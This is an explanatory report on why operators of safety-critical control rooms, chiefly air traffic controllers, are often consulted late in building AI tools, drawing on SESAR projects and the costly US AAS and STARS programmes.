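# Involving operators early in the design of AI for safety-critical control rooms

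## Control rooms, the AI tools entering them, and the stages of a development project

In a control room, a few people called operators run a process they cannot see directly, such as a region's air traffic, a power grid or a nuclear reactor. They follow the process on screens, keep it within safe limits and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers are now building control-room tools with machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Whether such a tool helps depends a good deal on how well its makers understand the job. Operators understand it best, but they are usually busy working. Early involvement means that operators take part in the project while the problem, the requirements and the division of work between person and machine can still change. Often, though, they first encounter the tool in a simulator trial, after its makers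 have made the main choices.

### The operator's job in one air traffic sector

A service provider, the organisation that runs air traffic control in a country or region, splits its airspace into blocks called sectors. An en-route sector lies between airports, and most aircraft in it are cruising or on their way to or from cruising height. Two air traffic controllers currently work a sector together, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"*, an economic analysis from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Commonly one talks to the pilots while the other plans ahead and deals with neighbouring sectors. Their first duty is to keep aircraft apart. En route and under radar, two aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict is a predicted breach of both limits at once.

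The controller's work mixes monitoring, predicting, deciding, instructing and coordinating. Each aircraft appears on the radar screen as a symbol labelled with its callsign, height and speed, and the controller scans for anything that departs from the plan. The controller also predicts where each aircraft will be some minutes later, which is hardest when it is climbing, because its rate of climb depends on a weight the controller usually does not know. The controller then decides whether to act, since some apparent conflicts resolve on their own and an instruction that solves one can create another further along. To instruct a pilot, the controller gives a clearance to fly a certain heading, level, speed or direct route, listens as the pilot repeats it, and corrects any mistake. The controller also agrees with the next sector on the height at which each aircraft will arrive, and passes on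 news of storms or closed military areas.

The supervisor of a control room decides when to split a busy sector or merge quiet ones, using information scattered over several systems (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*). *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) attributes the main limit on airspace capacity to controllers' ability to monitor traffic, more than to the minimum distances between aircraft. Staffing limits and costs help explain why service providers are interested in AI. *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* estimates that in Europe, air traffic control constraints, mainly staff shortages, cost airlines about €1.9 billion a year in delays, and that employing the controllers costs about €2.9 billion.

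Grid operators keep currents and voltages within limits across a whole network, and often have time to test a remedy in simulation before they switch any equipment. A reactor crew runs a single plant. The crew has long quiet stretches, follows written procedures when something goes wrong, and has automatic protection that can shut the reactor down without them.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Most AI now in live use helps people plan. One recent example is SMART, a US Federal Aviation Administration tool that proposes reroutes around weather and congestion. It spread from the Washington area to Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville in October 2026, according to *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026). European suppliers and service providers showed related tools in November at EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental air traffic organisation. *Key takeaways from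 FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) lists a flight predictor from Indra, a method from ENAV for reconfiguring airspace, and a Leonardo program that balances flights against capacity.

Power companies use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven results and results that nobody can audit hold back wider use. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, has a tool that checks the paperwork for connecting new power plants. PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, expects further uses in outage planning and forecasting but rules out autonomous operation of the grid.

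Advisory tools come closer to the operator's own decisions. An advisory is a proposed action that the operator may accept, change or reject. The best-documented example is GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It shows operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, with the evidence for and against each, so that they compare options instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. The tool looks ahead up to 24 hours, and *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of research on rerouting power by switching, describes its use as day-ahead, so even this tool is closer to planning than to live control.

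Mussi and colleagues define a "last time to decide" for every action, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will trip at 15:00 and the remedy takes 20 minutes, the operator must start it by 14:40. A plan that arrives the evening before leaves time for a second opinion. An advisory that arrives at 14:38 leaves two minutes to judge it, and one that arrives at 14:41 is too late.

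EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* (undated) describes the existing aids for keeping aircraft apart minute by minute as limited to detecting conflicts. ARGOS is the planned next system for EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre (MUAC), which controls upper airspace. It would list conflict-free solutions, propose the best, and carry some out automatically under certain conditions, such as in night traffic. MUAC describes its automation strategy as aiming to fully automate separation in basic situations and support the controller in complex ones. Controllers would therefore get much less practice with easy cases while still having to handle the hard ones.

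Some research agents issue instructions themselves, so far only to simulated aircraft. DLR built a digital controller named DIRC that can take over tasks from a human partner. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes the aim as having one human controller per sector instead of two. In simulations, a human working with DIRC handled up to 25 percent more traffic than the maximum now specified for a sector, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). This is the developer's best-case figure, and the announcement gives no result for two humans handling the same traffic. In Britain, Project Bluebird's agents issue clearances in the simulated airspace of *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). The power grid agents in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*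 (2026) run engineering studies at a person's request and do not switch lines.

Corry reports that certification was described at the November meeting as a critical hurdle to using these agents in a live control room, and that a dedicated standard, ED-324, is still being developed. In the nuclear industry, the discussion is largely about future plants. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, expect operators of advanced reactors to supervise automation and do little by hand during routine operation. They add that the regulator is still studying how higher levels of autonomy would affect the human role.

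### An illustrative conflict tool

An invented tool, roughly ARGOS without the autonomous part, can serve as an example. It supports the two controllers of one en-route sector. Its developers trained it on recordings of past flights through that sector and the instructions controllers gave those flights. Every few seconds it takes in the position, height, speed and flight plan of each aircraft in or near the sector and predicts their paths for the next ten minutes. When it finds a conflict, it marks the pair on the radar screen and proposes a change of heading or level for one of the two. The controller accepts, changes or rejects the advisory, and nothing reaches the pilot unless the controller sends it.

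Suppose two airliners are converging at 35,000 feet, and the tool predicts they will pass 3 nautical miles apart in eight minutes. It proposes that one of them turn ten degrees to the right. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so the turn moves it 8 × sin 10°, or about 1.4 nautical miles, away from its old track every minute. That adds up to more than 8 miles after six minutes but less than 3 after two, so an early turn can be gentler than a late one. But an early turn relies on a longer and less certain prediction, and the aircraft might have passed at a safe distance without it. Someone on the project has to choose how early the advisory should appear, and a controller with ten years in the sector will probably have a view on this.

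### The stages of a project

A project to build the conflict tool would go through seven stages. Real projects overlap them and use other names.

| Stage | What the project team does | What becomes hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Chooses the problem and divides the work: the tool proposes, the controller decides | The division of work, and any promise of more traffic or fewer staff that won the funding |
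| Requirements | Writes testable statements of what the tool must and must not do, such as how far ahead it must warn | The scope and price in the supplier's contract |
| Design and model building | Selects recordings, defines a good solution, trains the model, designs the display | The data and the definition of "good", because changing either means training and testing again |
| Risk assessment | Looks for hazards, meaning conditions of the system that can lead to an accident, and picks safeguards | The safety argument, which assumes one particular division of work |
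| Training | Writes the course and teaches the controllers | Course dates, staff rosters and the habits that controllers form |
| Validation | Checks in realistic conditions that the finished tool does what its users need | The design as a whole: small settings can still move, but a deep fault means delay or cancellation |
| Entry into service | Starts using the tool with live traffic | Traffic and staffing levels that rely on the tool, and skills that controllers no longer practise |

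These choices are hard to reverse mostly because of money and time. EUROCONTROL's *Principle 3* (2019), a chapter of its white paper on human factors in air traffic systems, describes the usual plan as a series of milestones. The team specifies the whole product, builds it, tests it against the specification and, at best, tries it on users shortly before training. According to the chapter, the specification is never quite right, and by the time anyone finds out, repair is extremely expensive or even impossible. The chapter bases this on experience and gives no cost figures, so it is a practitioners' judgement. It is still plausible, because the team commits to a design at the start, when the problem looks simple, and encounters the surprises in operation.

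Machine learning makes a model easier to change, since a team can retrain it without rewriting the program around it. It helps much less with the tests, the safety argument and the training course, which all describe the old model's behaviour.

In nuclear projects, early choices shape much of the later design work. Morrow and Hughes Green advise designers to define early how people will run the plant. Under Part 53, a US licensing rule that the regulator finalised in 2026, the designer classifies a plant by whether it can deal with accidents without any action from the operators. This classification helps determine how much human factors work the project must do. The designers then list the plant's essential functions, assign each to people, to automation or to the physics of the plant, and work out what the operators must perceive, decide and do. Screens, procedures, staffing and training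 all follow from that analysis, so a wrong assignment causes problems later.

### The human-centred design cycle

ISO 9241-210, an international standard for human-centred design, sets out a loop in place of the single pass. After planning the process, the team goes through four activities:

1. It studies the context of use: who the users are, what they do, and in what surroundings.
2. It specifies what the users need.
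3. It produces a design, which can be a sketch or a rough prototype.
4. It evaluates the design against the needs, and returns to whichever earlier activity the result calls into question.

For the conflict tool, a first round might use only drawings of the radar screen with advisories on them. If controllers point out that a proposed turn would send an aircraft into a neighbour's sector, the team has found the problem after making only a drawing. The rounds end when the design meets the users' needs or, as *Principle 3* more modestly puts it, when the team is confident that only minor surprises remain.

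An iterative design cycle can fit inside a project with fixed milestones, but according to *Principle 3*, the project has to plan the rounds in its proposal. Otherwise, there will be no budget for programmers to build prototypes in the early months. The chapter also warns against confusing the cycle with agile software development, in which teams build and review a product feature by feature. Users may approve every feature and still find that the whole product makes no sense when they use it at the desk.

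DLR applied the standard to DIRC. *LOKI* (Bruder, Schulze Kissing and colleagues, 2024), a presentation named after the project that produced the digital controller, gives the dates. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment, held a workshop on the context of use in 2022. Controllers specified their requirements in another workshop that year and answered an online survey in 2023. Workshops in 2023 and 2024 evaluated the design against the requirements, and a validation study with controllers was due in autumn 2025. This is far more contact with users than a single trial at the end. However, the process starts with planning how to design an AI-based system and has no step for asking controllers whether they want a digital colleague at all.

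### Four degrees of involvement

User involvement can mean very different things. At a minimum, a specialist sits behind the controllers, notes what they look at and when they act, and reports back to the engineers. The controllers have no say, but observing them may be the best way to learn about habits so familiar that nobody would think to mention them. It also shows how the job as operators carry it out (work as done) differs from the job as designers and procedures describe it (work as imagined).

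In consultation, the team shows operators the conflict tool's ten-minute warning and asks what they think, but remains free to ignore the answer. In joint design, controllers and engineers work out the warning time together, trying different values on recorded traffic until they find one that both can defend, though a manager may still overrule them. Where operators share the decision, the project cannot set the warning time without their agreement. In the strict sense, participatory design requires users to share in the decisions, so observation and consultation do not qualify, however often they happen. Checking what happened the last time the operators objected is a fairly reliable way to tell which arrangement a project uses.

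The degree of operator involvement and its timing vary independently. Controllers with a veto at validation have a lot of power, but they can use it only to accept the tool or delay it. Controllers whom the team merely consults at the concept stage might persuade it to solve a different problem. By DLR's description, DIRC's developers consulted controllers and pilots early and repeatedly, taking in feedback at several points from design workshops to simulator trials. The partners listed in Bruder and colleagues also include the AI group of the international federation of controllers' associations, which may have had more influence than the word "feedback" suggests.

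## Why operators are usually consulted late

The claim that operators are usually consulted late rests on practitioners' experience, since nobody appears to have counted how many projects do this. The evidence on the causes is also uneven. It consists of practitioners' accounts, project documents and one small set of interviews, which can show that a cause delays consultation on some projects but not how much of the delay it explains. Most of the causes would apply even on a project where everybody supported involving operators.

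### Operator time goes to the simulator trial

A research funding proposal has to list tasks, dates and results. A real-time simulation, in which controllers work simulated traffic at normal speed, suits this format well because it has a date, a room, a fixed number of participants and figures for the final report. An early conversation about whether controllers want the tool is much less predictable, and a "no" would be awkward for a team that has just won the money to build it. So the plan tends to reserve the controllers' days for the simulation.

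Several projects in SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, appear to consult controllers late. DIALOG is an AI assistant meant to reduce controllers' workload at peak times. The SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking, the EU partnership that runs the programme, plans to evaluate user acceptance in the final validation. In TAPAS, a project on explaining AI decisions, Spanish controllers tried the system in real-time simulations, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results. The project already had a version ready to simulate by then, though controllers could still influence how much the system explained.

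The *Report of the Liaison Officer to SESAR and EASA* from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes Italian and German controllers volunteering for trials of CODA, a digital assistant, in November 2024 and March 2025 (Baumgartner, 2026). IFATCA was involved earlier in AWARE, a project on human-machine collaboration, and helped design the scenarios well before the validation exercises planned for April 2026. Helping to design scenarios lets controllers influence which situations the system must handle, but not necessarily its purpose.

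The funder's wording also suggests late consultation. FASI's *Support to programme execution on SESAR architecture* (2025), a grants site's copy of a SESAR call, lists workforce involvement in deployment planning, training and engagement "to gain social acceptance" of the planned changes, which have already been chosen by deployment. But because the call is about deployment, we would expect it to describe workforce involvement at that stage.

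These examples are only suggestive. None of them gives a breakdown of controller days, and public descriptions probably overstate the share of controllers' time spent on trials, because trials make better publicity than workshops. One counterexample is the British service provider NATS, which is developing support tools that could let a controller work a wider range of sectors. It shows prototypes to current controllers to get their feedback, according to its *Collaborating to increase flexibility of controller validations* (2024).

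### The contract fixes the specification

When a service provider buys a system, both sides want a detailed specification before building starts, the supplier to set a price and the buyer to have a standard for rejecting bad work. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US review of human factors in air traffic control, describes the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure at the time. The agency wrote the functional and performance requirements, asked for bids, reviewed the designs and then tested them. Its policy called for users to take part, but managers feared "requirements creep", in which users ask for more as they see more and every addition costs money. Keeping users at a distance from the design is one way to prevent changes to the specification.

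The best evidence on this cause comes from *Toward a Human Systems Integration Approach to the Design and Operation* (Disdier, Masson and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with seven employees of a company that supplies critical systems. Most of them worked on air traffic control for the French air force. The engineers had to specify the system in depth before development could start, and until then their contact with customers and users consisted of working groups and e-mails. Even after the engineers had built something, people outside the company mostly saw slides and mock-ups they could not operate.

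One interviewee described a project that was required from the start to digitise the strips controllers use to track flights. The team spent 18 months on the feature and offered two interfaces, but the clients rejected both because they did not see how either would fit their operational needs. They could have discovered this problem much earlier by trying a rough version.

The contract also determined whom the engineers could talk to. They dealt mainly with the organisation that funds and approves the system. That organisation has no expertise in air traffic control, so it takes advice from an air force centre that includes former controllers. These advisers no longer control traffic, so their idea of the job may be out of date. They also rotate between posts, and those who state a need are rarely the ones who later check whether the system meets it. Disdier and colleagues call the arrangement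 understandable, given the number of users. One interviewee said work went much more efficiently with customers who had no such intermediaries.

A former military controller among the seven gave another reason for delay. The customer's side encouraged experts like him not to work closely with the developers early on, because an expert who has not committed to a design can contradict it more easily later. This is sensible for the customer because it keeps the power to refuse, but it also makes refusal the main thing an expert can do.

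All seven interviewees worked for one supplier, and people whose work has been rejected have some reason to blame the client. The researchers chose them for convenience and interviewed no clients. Still, the interviews provide an insider account of how projects went from specification to rejection, which general complaints about procurement do not. They also suggest that changing the development method would not be enough. Some of the company's projects combined a highly detailed initial specification with agile development, and it then became unclear which version of the specification the finished system had to satisfy.

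### Few controllers can leave the roster

When a controller spends a day in a design workshop, someone else has to cover for them in the control room, and licensing limits who can. In parts of NATS's operation, controllers hold licences for only one or two sectors, so the substitute has to come from a small group. If the project wants people with long experience of a particular sector, the group is smaller still.

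The staff shortage is well documented. Civil Aviation Social Dialogue's *Air Traffic Management Working group meeting* (2023), the minutes of an EU forum for employers and unions, mentions shortages and a coming wave of retirements. IFATCA's *Our Commitment* also reports shortages and blames them on years of lobbying for cost cuts. IFATCA is a union-like federation with an interest in reporting shortages, but the employers at the EU forum reported them too.

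There is less evidence that shortages keep controllers out of design work. The National Research Council called the main barriers to user participation "logistical and economic". EUROCONTROL's 2019 white paper *Human Factors Integration in ATM System Design*, which contains *Principle 3*, recommends having users available throughout a project but acknowledges that this is hard when there are few controllers. Baumgartner thanks IFATCA's representatives for giving some of their free time. None of these accounts gives the number of requests for controllers that a service provider turned down.

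A shortage of controllers may explain why consultation is brief, but it does not by itself explain why consultation comes late. The timing also depends on how the team schedules the controllers' days in the project plan. Suppose the team building the conflict tool can have six controllers for ten days, or 60 controller-days. If the trial takes all ten days, none are left for work on the concept. Cutting the trial to eight days would free 12 controller-days, enough for a two-day workshop with the same six people at the start.

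### Designers and controllers have different models of the work

IFATCA's *Reducing the Gap Between Designers and Users*, by Laursen, Smoker and colleagues, makes the fullest argument about designers' thinking. It starts from the two ways aviation deals with uncertainty, which are preparation, including procedures, training and equipment, and real-time adaptation, mostly by controllers and pilots. Preparation alone is not enough because designers cannot foresee every situation. Controllers quite often improvise because of novel events, other people's mistakes or the shortcomings of their own equipment.

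Yet the argument continues that designers have historically tried to replace operators or limit their authority. A milder approach gives the routine work to the machine and the rare, difficult cases to the person. Laursen and colleagues use the term "left-over" design for the expectation that people will take over in abnormal conditions. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in the 1980s that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These tasks are hard, and the operator is less prepared for them because they are now further from the process.

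The paper traces late consultation to two models of the work, drawn from the psychologist Gary Klein. Designers think about how the system works (its parts, connections and control logic) and how it commonly breaks down, including through human limitations. Users think about how to make the system work, by spotting anomalies and finding workarounds, and how they themselves might get confused.

The conflict tool's designer knows that it predicts paths from positions, speeds and flight plans, and that it fails if any of these is missing. On a stormy afternoon, all three are available, but the controller knows that pilots will soon ask to fly around the clouds, making the flight plans useless, and wants to know whether the tool takes the storm into account. A team that considers the designer's description complete has no reason to consult a controller until it has a screen to show. By then,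 the product is already built around the job as designers imagine it, and the controller has to find out where that differs from the actual work.

Laursen and colleagues also point to a conflict of values. Designers may want to improve working life, while managers want to meet the organisation's objectives, especially economic ones, and a design that favours the managers' side can leave controllers less room to adapt. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2024), a longer version of the argument, softens the claim that these values conflict to say that they "may be in tension". Both versions conclude that designers and operators need new ways of working together and that the regulator should make these permanent.

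The premise that nobody can foresee everything is hard to dispute. It is enough to support early involvement, because it means somebody who knows the exceptions should help decide which tasks go to the machine. The paper's further conclusion, that people must remain actively involved in control, does not follow for every task. Automatic reactor shutdown, for example, is useful partly because it does not wait for anybody.

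The paper is weak evidence about designers because it contains no new data, its authors all represent the controllers' federation, and its main example, the Boeing 737 MAX, comes from the cockpit. EUROCONTROL, which has different interests, similarly complains in its white paper that projects often design the technical side first and deal with the human side afterwards. It adds that controllers' screens tend to follow the software's data instead of the order in which controllers work. This too is a judgement from experience. The cause may also run partly the other way, with designers imagining the job because their project never sent them to see it.

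### Human factors work becomes a separate deliverable

Human factors specialists cannot replace operators, but they often bring them into a project, so if the specialists join late, the operators probably will too. EUROCONTROL describes human factors in air traffic control as a "mandatory add-on", with its own departments, assessments and requirements. Car makers, by contrast, employ such specialists in the unit that designs the cockpit.

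According to EUROCONTROL, service providers historically put human factors in their safety departments because they saw human error as the main source of incidents. Specialists were then asked to find where people might make mistakes with a given design, so they could not start until a design existed. Many of the usual methods, such as workload questionnaires, eye tracking and heartbeat measures, also require something for a person to use. Engineers, meanwhile, often receive human factors requirements that they cannot build to or test, such as "The display must support awareness of the traffic". A team can therefore complete the assessment as one more item on a checklist and believe that it has taken users into account.

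The National Research Council found much the same in American procurement two decades earlier. Military specifications for human factors had produced a "ritualistic response" from contractors who did not want to spend more than they had to. The US Air Force then tried placing its own specialists in projects from the start to impose requirements on the contractors. This worked fairly well while senior officers backed it, but declined when they retired. A later army programme had qualified people check designs at set stages, but these checks could also seem more like a formality than a rigorous review.

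EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Integration in Future ATM Systems* (2000) urged projects to include human factors throughout the life of a system. Nineteen years later, the organisation's white paper still found the field poorly integrated into design. Because the problem has lasted so long, ignorance of the advice is unlikely to be the cause. However, nearly all the complaints come from human factors specialists or people sympathetic to them, and describe the marginal position of the specialists' own profession. It is harder to tell how much that position explains the absence of operators, since a project can consult controllers without any specialist, and some do.

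### Staff bodies lose their funded place

Unions and professional associations can send controllers to speak for their colleagues, but someone has to pay for their time and travel. At a meeting of the air traffic working group of the EU's Civil Aviation Social Dialogue on 18 April 2023, the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) and the Air Traffic Controllers European Unions Coordination (ATCEUC) objected that they had not been able to participate properly in developing SESAR projects because their contracts had not yet been renewed. According to the minutes, the European Commission advised them to raise the matter in SESAR's Governing Board, where they were represented.

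The previous programme, SESAR 2020, had paid for such advice, as the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Provision of Professional Staff Organisation expertise for the execution of SESAR 2020* confirms. Its successor, SESAR 3, began in September 2021, but according to IFATCA (2024), EU financial and administrative rules meant that no money was available for IFATCA's SESAR work until the second quarter of 2023.

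New contracts followed soon after the meeting. The SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's *Provision of Professional Staff Organisation Expertise to the Digital European Sky Programme* (2023) lists five, signed between 29 June and 28 July 2023 and worth €200,000 each. They went to ETF, ATCEUC, IFATCA, a pilots' association and a federation of air traffic safety electronics staff. According to the notice, EU law obliges the programme to involve such bodies in its research and development. The programme therefore had a legal duty to involve them throughout, but there was no money for this during most of the first two years.

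SESAR chose projects before the new contracts existed. By the April meeting, it had already completed a funding round in which some exploratory research projects missed out. IFATCA (2025) reports that it represented the staff bodies in the Governing Body from 2021 to December 2024, but a seat on a board that oversees a whole programme is of little use for discussing what one particular tool should do.

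The minutes are good evidence that the unions complained and that the contracts had lapsed, but they contain no example of a project that would have turned out differently. Individual controllers could also still take part through their employers. The situation has since improved. According to Baumgartner, IFATCA contributed to more than a dozen SESAR projects and advisory bodies in the year to February 2026. Seven research consortia invited it to join their bids in 2025, and two of the bids succeeded. The bid stage is about as early as an organisation can get involved. National practice may lag behind, as IFATCA (2026) lists weak engagement with professional associations among the persistent problems in Europe.

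### Machine-learning projects start from the data they have

Air traffic service providers keep large archives of radar tracks, flight plans and instructions to pilots. A machine-learning team with access to these archives can start at once on problems the data covers, such as predicting where an aircraft will be in ten minutes or what the controller will do next. The data does not show what the controller would have liked help with. For example, the tiring part of a stormy afternoon may be phoning three neighbouring sectors about detours. If nobody has recorded those calls in a usable form, the team has little to train a model on and may never learn that they matter. It sets a goal that suits the data, and controllers later evaluate how well the tool meets it.

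The mechanism is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. In its 2024 guidance, IFATCA lists the models' "extreme dependency" on their datasets among the technical challenges, and separately asks for ways to share operators' feedback with system developers. In its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026), IFATCA wondered whether research expectations for AI are too ambitious for controllers' core tasks. It sees more promise in prediction from large amounts of data, for example on weather and traffic flow, and in processing voice and images. This is one federation's doubt about where the research is heading, and it does not establish how any project picked its goal.

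At least one team says it began differently. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the MAHALO project asked how much AI to use, where it would help most, and whether it should act alone or support the controller, before building a machine-learning system that detects and resolves en-route conflicts. This is the project's own account, and its engineers could have asked these questions without consulting controllers.

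The habit of starting from what is technically possible is also much older than the current wave of machine learning. In 2019, EUROCONTROL complained of ideas for touch screens, speech recognition and augmented reality that made new technology an end in itself. Large archives probably strengthen this existing habit in air traffic research.

### What developers can say in their defence

One reason developers have to wait is that early concepts are too vague to judge. The French interviewees found that users had trouble imagining a system that did not yet exist, which led to misunderstandings. EUROCONTROL admits that its own discipline has few methods that work before there is a prototype. But developers can ask about the work before they ask for a verdict on a design, since a controller can describe last week's worst hour without seeing one. Prototypes can also be cheap. The National Research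 Council cites air traffic developers who let users try a system in simulation while major changes were still inexpensive.

Developers also say that users ask for what they already know. EUROCONTROL largely agrees. When projects leave the screen design to controllers, it says, they most often get the current system with a slightly different look. Its white paper describes a case in which controllers were overlooking certain targets on the radar screen and asked for more and brighter colours. Earlier projects had granted such requests one by one, until nobody could say what principle governed the colours. The specialists stopped discussing colours and asked the controllers to rank the items by importance. They then calculated contrasts to match, so that the most urgent conflict alert stood out most from the background.

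The controllers in this case were right about the problem and the priorities, but less good at choosing the remedy. The objection is therefore a sound one against letting users design the screen by request, but the specialists could not have produced the ranking without them. Attachment to familiar tools can also have reasons beyond habit. In a contribution to the same white paper, the psychologist Marc Hassenzahl suggests that controllers may insist on paper flight strips because handling the strips helps them feel in control of rather abstract work. However, the National Research Council recalls strong initial resistance to radar in civilian air traffic control, where waiting for the users' approval would have been a mistake.

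A related complaint is that different groups of controllers, asked at different times, may give incompatible answers, and that demands can grow during the project. The National Research Council and EUROCONTROL both accept this. The problem is costly, particularly under a fixed-price contract, which is a reason for the team to record why it made each choice and to limit how often it reopens one. Consulting controllers late does not make them agree, and it leaves less money to deal with their disagreements.

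Finally, simulators yield measurable results, which a sponsor reasonably wants before paying for more. But those results depend on the test conditions. EUROCONTROL notes that teams often run such tests with normal traffic, all systems working and every position staffed, and that under these conditions it is "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything". A trial of the conflict tool could measure how quickly controllers resolve conflicts with and without it, but not whether they would rather have had help with the phone calls. By the time of the trial, the team has probably spent most of the budget.

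## Evidence that timing matters: US air traffic programmes and studies of user involvement

Late consultation does harm largely because a tool costs more to correct after the simulator trial than before it. The best public record on this comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because Congress and its auditors closely followed two of the agency's expensive failures. The FAA asked controllers for a great many opinions on the first, the Advanced Automation System (AAS), but for very few on the second, STARS, between signing the contract and nearly finishing the software. Neither system used machine learning. SMART, an AI planning tool, does, but the FAA began using it only in September 2026, so there are no results yet.

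### AAS: many opinions and no way to choose between them

AAS was the centrepiece of a modernisation programme that the FAA announced in 1981, according to Hilburn, Squires and colleagues in *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*. It was meant to give controllers new workstations, displays and software, and to replace their paper flight strips with electronic ones. The FAA set up teams of controllers to help design the screens. In 1994, it restructured AAS and cancelled the part meant for the airspace around airports. By then, the estimated cost had risen from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

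*Human Factors Lessons Learned in the Design and Implementation of Air Traffic*, an article from the late 1990s, reports that controllers' preferences often changed with the group the developers asked. This is unsurprising, since a controller's preferences come from experience with particular airspace. The article adds that people do not always perform better with the design they prefer, and that controllers who volunteer for such work tend to be more skilled and keener on technology than their colleagues. A system has to suit "a below average controller on a bad day", and such a controller is unlikely to be among the volunteers.

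The same thing could happen with the conflict tool. Controllers from a quiet sector might want its advisories ten minutes ahead, while those from a busy one might find so many early warnings a nuisance. If the team changes the setting after each visit, it will spend a lot of money and end up with the preference of whoever came last. The team could instead try both settings on recorded traffic and measure how well controllers from each sector do. The results would at least give it a reason to choose one setting, or to let the setting vary by sector.

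Controllers' changing preferences were not the main reason AAS failed. In *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (1999), his testimony as inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, Mead calls software problems the programme's "Achilles' heel", and Hilburn and colleagues use AAS to illustrate what happens without proper systems engineering. Still, AAS suggests that asking users early and often is not enough. In a 1994 review, the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that works for the FAA, recommended using controller teams at better times, checking their opinions against objective data, and having a procedure for weighing the ideal design against the affordable one.

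### STARS: a gap between the requirements and the finished display

The Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) replaced the cancelled part of AAS. It was to bring new computers and colour displays to 172 facilities that handle traffic near airports, at a cost of about $940 million. To save time, the FAA decided to adapt a commercial product. In September 1996, it awarded the contract to Raytheon, whose proposal relied on systems developed for controllers in other countries. The first site, Boston, was to start work in December 1998.

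Accounts differ on how much controllers contributed at the start. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997), a member of the controllers' union led the group that developed the requirements, and controllers took part in the process that selected Raytheon. *Human Factors Lessons Learned* says working controllers had minimal involvement in the requirements. Both could be right if a few union representatives did most of the controllers' work on the requirements.

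For about a year after the contract, the FAA did not have controllers from a range of facilities evaluate the system. A team from seven facilities visited Raytheon's laboratory in the autumn of 1997, when development was nearly complete and formal acceptance testing was due to begin in January.

The FAA acknowledged in its human factors plan of February 1995 that the schedule left no time for human factors design. Engineers had estimated that developing and testing the software would take 32 months, but the FAA allowed 25. It planned a human factors evaluation of the original design but never carried it out.

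The controllers complained about ordinary things. STARS displayed information in opaque windows that could hide an aircraft. On the old equipment, a controller changed the brightness by turning a knob while watching the traffic, but STARS required four keystrokes and a trackball. The old display drew a tail behind each aircraft to show where it had been, and STARS replaced this with widely spaced dots. Nextgov's *Controllers* (1997) reported that Tim Helsing, a controller at Baltimore/Washington airport, complained that the new system needed more steps for the same work.

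The writing space shows how a product can meet its specification and still be awkward to use. The contract required the workstation shelf to hold the keyboard, the trackball and two pads of paper of stated sizes. They all fit, but only if the controller pushed the keyboard and trackball to where they were hard to use. A controller with a cardboard model of the shelf could probably have spotted this in a few minutes.

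### What the STARS redesign cost

In October 1997, the inspector general had an estimate for only one repair, making the windows transparent. It was expected to cost $1 million and take two months of software development, which is small for a programme of this size. A proper evaluation then found many more problems. *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (Mead, 1998) reports 98 that affected controllers and 106 that affected maintenance technicians. By March 1998, the FAA had designs that users accepted for 87 of the 98 controller problems, including prototypes that replaced the windows with icons, function keys and knobs.

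According to Mead's 1999 testimony, the FAA told Congress that September that it might need a larger sum, another $293.9 million. More than $190 million of this, about a fifth of the original programme cost, was for changes to the way controllers and technicians interact with the system. The FAA now expected the full system to start work in June 2001, 30 months late. In December 1998, controllers checked the changes on an interim version that combined the new displays with the old computers. They found that 7 of the 98 problems remained and identified 10 new ones.

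Later figures are higher but harder to interpret. AVweb's *…Affecting WAAS and STARS…* reports GAO's finding that the accelerated schedule left no time to consult end users and led to a badly designed interface. This added half a billion dollars and three years, and the FAA ended up planning 122 fewer systems. However, GAO's *National Airspace System*, a status report from September 2002, warns that by then the programme bore little resemblance to the 1996 version. The FAA had officially changed the programme's cost, schedule and requirements twice, so the difference between the totals reflects those changes as well as the cost of the redesign.

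The $190 million is therefore the best available figure for the redesign, but it is an early estimate, and it does not measure the extra cost of consulting controllers late. If controllers had raised the same objections in 1995, the FAA would still have had to pay for a different display from the one Raytheon was offering. The extra cost is the difference between making the changes then and making them later, and nobody seems to have estimated what they would have cost in 1995. On the other hand, the $190 million leaves out the cost of running the old equipment for longer.

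The delay had several causes. Raytheon had already missed a software milestone on 1 September 1997, before the team of controllers visited, partly because it was slow to hire developers. New code grew from an estimated 119,000 lines to 370,000 by February 1999, and the sources give no separate figure for the new displays. Seven of the 30 months could be time the FAA had cut from its engineers' estimate.

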